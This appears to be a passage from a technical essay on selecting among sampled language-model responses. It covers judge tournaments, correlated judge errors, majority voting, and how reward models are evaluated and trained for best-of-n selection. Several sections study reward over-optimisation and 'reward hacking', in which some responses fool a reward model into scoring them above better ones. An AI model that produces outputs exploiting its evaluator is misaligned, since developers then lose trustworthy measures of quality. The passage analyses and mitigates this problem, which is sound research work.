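With $p = 0.8$, the chance that a surviving response is correct rises from 20% to 30%, 42%, 57% and 71% after successive rounds. So a 16-response knockout with one vote per match returns a correct response 71% of the time, even though any particular correct response may well lose.

This requires the judge to do better than chance on every pairing of a correct response with an incorrect one. Chen and colleagues also propose a league, which ranks responses by their win rate against random opponents. The league can work even if the judge consistently gets some pairs wrong, but it needs some correct response to have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, which the first condition does not guarantee.

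They tested both methods on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models that are now several generations old. The knockout raised accuracy from 45% to 55% with 64 responses, and the league raised it to 53% with 16. When both methods started from the same responses, neither was consistently better. For the league, comparing each of 16 responses with four or five opponents worked about as well as comparing it with all 15.

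*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives a condition under which comparing all pairs and choosing the response with the most wins always picks an acceptable response. The condition is that the judge is right whenever it compares an acceptable response with an unacceptable one. If there are $B$ unacceptable responses, each acceptable one then has at least $B$ wins, while an unacceptable one can beat only the other $B-1$. The judge's choices between two acceptable responses don't matter.

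This condition requires much less than a correct ranking. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares all pairs when it needs a rating for every response, but runs a knockout tournament when it needs only the best one.

### Tournaments with recent models

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, compared several tournaments on the same eight responses per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the responses, and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them. Each match had five votes, and each vote considered a different aspect of the responses, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. In one of their tasks, the model reads the moves of a chess game and must supply a legal destination for the last piece moved. Here are the results on 300 such problems:

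| Method | Matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One response, no selection | 0 | 57.3% |
| Most common answer | 0 | 52.7% |
| Single-elimination knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 72.3% |
| All pairs, most wins | 28 | 75.7% |
| A correct response is among the eight | – | 80.0% |

Comparing all pairs closes more than half of the gap between a single-elimination knockout and the 80% ceiling. Guan and Du nevertheless recommend the knockout, because they conclude that it captures most of the available signal with few judgements. The gain from comparing all pairs is larger than the random draw would explain, since five draws gave knockout accuracies between 68.7% and 71.3%. But the gain is only 17 problems out of 300, on one task with one pair of models. Comparing all pairs takes four times as many judgements, though they can all run at the same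 time, whereas each round of a knockout has to wait for the previous one to finish.

Counting wins does better here than in the calculation with 16 ranked responses because any correct response counts as a success. The judges picked the correct response in 88% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, so correct responses usually end up with more wins. In a knockout, a single misjudged match can eliminate the only correct response.

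The tournament format mattered less when Guan and Du asked the models for good chess moves instead of legal ones and scored the moves with a chess engine. Single elimination scored slightly higher than double elimination or the Swiss system with GPT-5.2, while double elimination was slightly ahead with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Guan and Du also replaced the five aspects with five repetitions of the general question "which solution is better?". On competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, asking the general question once per match gave 66.7% accuracy with GPT-5.2, and asking it five times gave 69.3%. Asking about five different aspects gave 82.7%. One would expect repetition to help much more if the judge's votes were independent, because the majority of five votes that were each 80% accurate would be right in 94% of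 matches.

Repeated votes help little if the judge makes the same mistake each time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates the correlation between errors in panels of language-model judges. For panels of copies of a Qwen3 model, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 on LLMBar, a standard test of such judges. For panels of MiniMax models, it was about 0.7. Mixing model families under a shared prompt didn't make the errors independent either.

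In its model, each comparison has its own chance of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread reflects the correlation between votes. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.95, the majority of three votes is right 80.01% of the time. The best of 16 responses then wins a knockout 41% of the time, the same as with a single vote. Lowering the correlation to 0.7 raises this to only 42%, compared with 64% for independent votes.

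Correlation also affects the most likely winner. As shown earlier, doubling Condorcet's sixty ballots changes the most likely winner at $p = 0.55$ from b to c, even if the second sixty are only copies of the first. Counting five near-identical votes from one judge as independent has a similar effect, because it makes the judgements look more reliable than they are and so pushes the result towards the top of the Kemeny ranking. Treating the five votes as roughly one would be more accurate.

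Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements makes some errors more likely. If a judge picks the wrong response in a pair 60% of the time, the majority of five independent votes is wrong 68% of the time, and with enough votes it is almost always wrong. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measure this effect by splitting the chance $e$ of misordering a pair into $e^2$, which they call squared bias, and $e(1-e)$, the variance. As judging becomes more consistent, the variance disappears, but the bias remains on pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong.

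Two small models generated 128 responses per problem and judged their own work on mathematics, programming and puzzles. With enough repetition, bias would account for an estimated 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. The best method repeatedly scored random groups of four responses, but its accuracy levelled off an average of 14 percentage points below the share of problems with at least one correct response. The gap was 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with eight responses per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

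Pairing responses with similar scores, as Singh and colleagues do, gave less consistent rankings than random pairing, probably because close pairs are harder to judge. But pairing by score had less bias on the programming problems, so neither method is clearly better. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues reduced bias by using a different model as the judge. This fits with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which finds that judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

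Consistency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In Guan and Du's experiments, between 2% and 11% of triples of responses produced a cycle in a single judge's preferences. If a judge made errors independently and was right 85% of the time on every pair, about 13% of triples would produce cycles, and lower accuracy would produce more. The low rate of cycles could mean either that the judges are more accurate on pairs that differ widely in quality or that they make consistent mistakes.

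The order of the responses can also sway judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* finds that swapping the order reversed the verdict 32% of the time for the weakest judge tested and 12% to 15% of the time for MiniMax models. In Guan and Du's tests of GPT-5.2's responses, the judge chose the first response only 32% to 36% of the time.

The sequential scan described earlier lists the current best response first in each comparison. If a judge prefers the second of two equally good responses 65% of the time, the last of 16 equally good responses wins the scan 65% of the time. Shuffling the responses prevents the scan from favouring any particular one, but the last comparison still has far too much influence.

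Guan and Du ask for each comparison in both orders, keep the verdict if the two answers agree, and otherwise choose at random. This cancels out a preference for position, but not for a property of the response itself, such as its length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate such a preference from real quality. A long response that keeps winning may be better, or the judge may favour long responses. Separating the two requires an assumption about how quality and length are related, or some comparisons with known answers. Across fifteen judges, the length bias was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones, so it makes sense to test for it before correcting it.

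### Responses that share an answer

Suppose a model answering a mathematics problem can produce one line of reasoning that gives X, with probability 0.30, and two that give Y, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.20. The most likely line gives X, but the most likely answer is Y, with a total probability of 0.45. Similarly, Condorcet's b can be most likely to be best without heading the most likely ranking, because its probability of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings it heads.

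Self-consistency, or majority voting over answers, estimates these totals by sampling many responses and returning the most common final answer. It doesn't need a judge, but it needs answers that can be matched, so it doesn't directly work for cover letters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why it can work even if a model is usually wrong. A correct answer with probability 0.3 will win the vote if the errors are spread thinly over many answers.

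But the totals measure how often the model gives each answer, not how likely each answer is to be right. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time, a vote over enough samples will almost certainly be wrong. More samples identify the model's most common answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is correct.

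This failure is common on hard problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested with small models. With only a few samples, neither the level of agreement nor the model's token-by-token uncertainty could show which problems to vote on. In the chess task described earlier, voting among eight responses was also less accurate than taking a single one.

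Reasoning at length before answering may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning can still make a model more accurate overall, but agreement among its samples becomes weaker evidence that they are right. Weighting votes by the model's confidence didn't beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, after correction for multiple tests.

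A judge can correct a wrong majority by choosing a less common answer, but it can also reject a correct majority. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls these changes rescues and regressions and recommends counting them separately. It also finds that the absence of any correct answer often limits selection. In Guan and Du's tests with 16 responses from GPT-5.2, 57% of problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament had no correct response. Their knockout missed an available correct response on only 1.1%.

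Votes and pairwise judgements can be combined. Suppose five of eight responses give X and three give Y. Of the 28 possible pairs, only the 15 that set an X against a Y help show which answer is right, so the other 13 can be skipped unless the quality of the explanation matters. If the Y responses win 9 of the 15 and judgements are independent with $p = 0.6$, the evidence favours Y by $1.5^3$, or about 3.4 to 1. Taking the 5–3 vote as prior odds for X reduces this to about 2 to 1 in favour of Y. The true odds are probably closer to even, because all 15 judgements compare the same two answers, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the wrong responses could get most of the comparisons wrong.

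## What does best-of-n selection need from a reward model?

A reward model scores each response on its own, so choosing among 16 responses takes 16 scores instead of up to 120 pairwise judgements. Best-of-n selection only keeps the response with the highest score. Doubling or cubing all the scores, or replacing them with the numbers 1 to 16 in the same order, doesn't change the choice. Errors that only rearrange the responses below first place don't change it either.

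A formula in *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) makes this explicit. Suppose a language model produces response $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and a lower-scoring response with probability $P_{<}(y)$. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

$$\bigl(P_{<}(y)+p(y)\bigr)^n - P_{<}(y)^n .$$

Best-of-n selects $y$ only if at least one of the n responses is $y$ and none scores higher. The formula depends only on the order of the scores.

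Reinforcement learning, the other main use of reward models, also depends on the sizes of the score differences. It makes high-scoring responses more likely and usually penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. With this penalty, the ideal model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where $r(y)$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Dividing every score by 100 has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times stronger.

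Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow. Training is slow when the scores vary little across the language model's responses to the same prompt. To test this, they treated one reward model's scores as the truth and compressed the differences between them without changing their order. A small language model trained on the compressed scores improved more slowly than copies trained with reward models that ordered only 59% to 66% of its responses correctly. Best-of-n would always have selected the same response with the compressed scores as with the original ones.

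### How pairwise accuracy can mislead

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that it puts in the right order. A reward model that orders 16 responses perfectly except for swapping the best two gets 119 of the 120 pairs right, but it picks the second-best response. If it instead puts the best response first and reverses the order of the other 15, it picks the best response despite getting only 15 pairs right, or 12.5%.

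Razin and colleagues use a similar extreme case. They prove that a reward model can train a language model faster than a perfectly accurate reward model does, even if it orders at most $2/m$ of the pairs correctly, where $m$ is the number of possible responses. For 16 responses, that is at most 15 of the 120 pairs.

Counting how often a reward model picks the best response can also mislead. If response quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses is on average 1.77 above the mean and the second-best is 1.28 above it. A reward model that always swaps the top two therefore keeps 73% of the possible gain over a random pick, even though it never picks the best response. A reward model that picks the best response half the time and the worst otherwise has no gain on average.

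A good test should therefore also measure the quality of the chosen response. For each of 1,000 prompts, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) measures how much better the chosen response is than a random one from the same set of eight. However, two other reward models provide the quality ratings, and they may share some of the tested model's errors.

The reward model with 15 correct pairs also works only when the best response is available. If we draw eight of the 16 responses at random, the best one is missing half the time, and this reward model then picks the worst of the eight. A reward model has to get the whole order right to pick the best response from every possible pool, including pools of two.

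This supports the argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, not accurately estimate the probability that one beats another. The paper's definition of a correct ranking also covers responses to different prompts, which best-of-n never compares.

For best-of-n selection, some parts of a reward model's ranking matter far more than others. With a perfect reward model, the best of 16 random responses is in the top tenth of what the language model can produce 81% of the time, compared with 19% for the better of two. Accuracy on random pairs therefore mostly measures how well a reward model orders responses that best-of-16 would rarely return.

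### Training on pairs or on the best response

The usual loss for training on pairs is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred response wins. If the training data instead identify the best response $b$ in a pool of n, developers can use a softmax loss on the scores $r_j$,

$$-\ln \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j}} ,$$

which uses only the first choice in the Plackett–Luce model. Its gradient raises the score of $b$ and lowers each rival's score in proportion to that rival's current share of the sum. Most of the correction therefore goes to rivals that might beat $b$, and the loss doesn't depend on their true order. A pairwise loss over all 120 pairs of 16 responses includes 105 that don't involve the best one.

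The two losses can favour different responses if a reward model is too simple to rank them all correctly. Suppose 16 responses have lengths 1 to 16, the shortest is the best, and among the others longer is better. If the reward model can use only length, the pairwise loss favours long responses, because that puts 105 of the 120 pairs in the right order. Best-of-16 then returns the longest response, which is the second-best. The softmax loss favours short responses, so best-of-16 returns the best one, but only 15 pairs are in the right order. If the best response is missing from a later pool, the reward model trained with the softmax loss picks the worst response in that pool.

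The softmax loss also discards information. Naming the best of 16 responses conveys at most 4 bits, whereas a full ranking conveys up to 44. Even comparisons between mediocre responses can help a neural reward model score good ones. If the reward model is flexible enough and people choose as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, both losses lead to the same scores given enough data, but the softmax loss needs more responses. Pairwise training therefore seems a sensible default unless the reward model is clearly too limited to learn the whole order.

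*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends training on complete rankings, partly because an annotator can rank five responses faster than they can label all ten pairs. The Plackett–Luce model of rankings, like Bradley–Terry, depends only on differences between scores. Training with it therefore doesn't teach an absolute scale of reward, contrary to the guide's claim that training on rankings does so and pairwise training doesn't. The guide's argument for rankings includes no test of pairwise training against training on the best response alone.

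Sun and colleagues tested an alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained a classifier to predict, from a response alone, whether it had won its comparison. The resulting score estimates how often a response beats typical opponents, much like a Borda score. Each reward model then chose the best of 500 responses, with a separate reward model used to simulate the annotators and measure quality. The classifiers generally chose better responses. The Bradley–Terry models did better only when fewer than 10% of the training labels were wrong, and human annotators usually make more errors than that.

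They also found that comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, since annotators often mislabel such pairs. It is unclear whether this would work with human annotators, who may find it much harder than simulated ones to compare, for example, a poem with a proof.

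Another option is to train the language model itself for best-of-n. In *Compute Aligned Training*, moving probability from worse responses to $y$ increases the chance that best-of-n returns $y$ at a rate of $n\,P_{<}(y)^{n-1}$. For $n = 16$, this rate is 0.0005 for a response that beats half of the others, 3.3 for one that beats 90% and 13.8 for one that beats 99%. Training therefore concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, so it is especially important that their scores are right.

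### Do benchmark scores predict better choices?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. It has 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. Some of the drop probably comes from choosing among four responses instead of two. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four 73% of the time if its three comparisons between the best response and the others were independent. The rate would be somewhat higher in practice because all three comparisons use the best response's score.

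Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores choose better responses. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from a language model with 8 billion parameters. Across seven sets of tasks, the correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and the average performance of the responses it chose was 0.87. This correlation is strong, but the reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The result is therefore less useful for deciding between two good reward models.

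It also doesn't show that picking one of four is a better test than comparing pairs, because Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also correlated well with best-of-n results. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark produced larger best-of-n gains in programming and mathematics.

Part of RewardBench 2 tests questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, with a gap larger than the spread among the correct answers. These results correlated less with best-of-n performance. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the lack of similar tasks in their best-of-n tests. It may also be because best-of-n needs only one correct answer at the top, and the size of the gap doesn't affect which answer is selected.

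Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 reward models. Very low scores tended to predict poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they were built from a different version of the language model than the one being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after reinforcement learning.

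The experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest one reason. The improvement in true reward after one round of training had a correlation of −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the language model's own responses, 0.83 with the variance of its scores, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. However, they tested only a handful of reward models and had deliberately given one of them perfect accuracy and low variance.

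Their results also suggest that benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a reward model for best-of-n. The reward model they trained only on other models' responses ordered 76% of such responses correctly, but only 59% of those from the language model they wanted to improve. The reward model they trained only on that language model's responses ordered 63% of other models' responses correctly and 66% of that language model's. Best-of-n selects among one language model's responses, so accuracy on those responses matters more than accuracy on a benchmark's.

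### Why more responses can make the result worse

Suppose 1% of a language model's responses contain something that fools the reward model into scoring them above all others, although they are only of average quality. The reward model orders the remaining responses perfectly, so its pairwise accuracy is 99%. If the quality of those responses again follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, best-of-n gives these results:

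| Responses | Chance that at least one fools the reward model | Average quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.50 |
| 24 | 21% | 1.53 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.02 |

With 500 responses, the reward model is almost useless despite its 99% accuracy. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which selecting harder for a high score eventually lowers quality.

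Generating more responses can improve the quality of the chosen one even as its score overstates that quality more. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 16 responses, the chosen one has an average quality of 1.25, and its score overstates its quality by 1.25 on average. With 500, both averages rise to 2.15. Generating more responses lowers average quality only if the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than those with slightly lower scores.

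If each score were the expected quality of a response given everything the reward model could detect, sampling more responses and picking the highest-scoring one would never lower quality on average. Over-optimisation therefore means the scores misestimate quality, particularly for the highest-scoring responses, where training data are often scarce.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a bound that captures the trade-off. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's ordinary responses, and let $C$ measure how rarely the language model produces good ones. If quality lies between 0 and 1, the shortfall from those good responses is at most a constant times

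$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} \;+\; \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon ,$$

once n is large enough. The first term falls because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely as before. The mean squared error can therefore also grow by a factor of up to n, and the average error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$.

The best n under this bound grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, so reducing the reward model's error to an eighth makes the best n about four times as large. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows with $\sqrt{n}$. But their bound can be far too pessimistic in practice, as the example with normally distributed errors shows.

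*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) claims that as n grows, the average quality of the chosen response either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is too general because it allows quality to be any bounded function of the score. Suppose a response has quality 1 if its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and quality 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.61 with 3 responses, 0.05 with 45 and 0.63 with 1,000. The claim holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Otherwise, someone who stops increasing n at the first peak could miss higher average quality at a larger n.

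Several experiments have found the predicted rise and fall. Huang and colleagues saw it in the accuracy of several language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Using more than 16 responses made the results worse. Khalaf and colleagues found a similar pattern in some of the reward models they trained with the same proportion of wrong labels. These models had only 44 million parameters, so the point at which quality began to fall is weak evidence about current systems.

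A good benchmark score doesn't rule out over-optimisation. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.1 on RewardBench 2, but *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports that the Skywork model's choices on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got much worse as it chose from more responses.

### Hedging and ensembles

The simplest remedy is to generate fewer responses. Khalaf and colleagues also study soft best-of-n, which picks response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$ instead of always taking the highest score. A large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and $\lambda = 0$ gives a random choice. They choose $\lambda$ or n using a sample of responses whose true quality is known, or which a better judge has at least rated. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than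 ordinary best-of-n with 50 or more responses.

Unlike ordinary best-of-n, the soft version depends on the sizes of the score differences, so a developer who rescales the scores has to choose $\lambda$ again. One setting may also not suit every purpose. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested four settings on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. No setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety-constraint violations under every type of scoring error, and the improvements were modest.

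Huang and colleagues propose a method that weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to responses below it. This limits how much more likely any response can become, even with unlimited samples. The method's guaranteed minimum performance doesn't fall as n grows, and its accuracy on GSM8K didn't decline as ordinary best-of-n's did. Users still have to decide how cautious to be, and the best choice depends on the reward model's error, which is unknown.

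A more direct approach is to lower the scores of responses that the reward model is unlikely to judge accurately. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for atypical responses, using a single reward model. This is roughly the opposite of picking the response most likely to be best, which can favour responses whose quality is uncertain. Lowering the scores of atypical responses helps if they tend to be bad responses with inflated scores, but it also penalises an atypical response that is excellent.

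Developers can also combine several reward models, such as by scoring each response with five models and using the lowest score. In the example where 1% of responses fool the reward model, a response would now have to fool all five. If the models' errors were independent, one response in ten billion would do so. If the same responses fooled all five, the ensemble would be no better than a single reward model.

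Averaging has the same limitation. If each reward model's error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $K$ scores has error variance

$$s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging five reward models reduces the variance by only 8%.

Reward models trained with different random seeds, or even built from different models, can still make the same errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) discusses a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to how wrong its scores were. They attributed this partly to all the members coming from the same language model. *From Curiosity to Caution* concludes from earlier work that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, and that the cost of several reward models makes ensembles impractical for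 many developers. An ensemble therefore seems worth its cost only if its members make different errors on the highest-scoring responses.

### Condorcet's problem in the training labels

These failures resemble the difference between the most likely winner and the most likely ranking, but they don't follow from it. Condorcet's two answers differ because the true order is uncertain, whereas the reward model that swaps the top two gives a single order with the wrong response first. In both cases, a measure based on every pair can favour the wrong choice when only first place matters.

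The length example also has a different cause, because the true order is known but the reward model is too simple to represent it. With more votes, the most likely winner and the top of the most likely ranking eventually agree, whereas generating more responses can worsen over-optimisation by making the reward model's errors more damaging.

Condorcet's problem arises directly when developers use noisy comparisons to label the best response in a pool. If his sixty voters were annotators who were each right 55% of the time, the softmax loss should treat b as the best response, even though c comes first in the most likely ranking. Better still, the training target could weight each response by its probability of being best instead of using a single winner. Malik and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using responses whose correctness they could check.

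None of the experiments above tests whether labelling the most likely winner produces a better reward model than labelling the top of the most likely ranking. Any benefit would probably be hard to detect, because in most pools both methods would choose the same response, and even in Condorcet's example b is only 2.6 percentage points more likely than c to be the right label.
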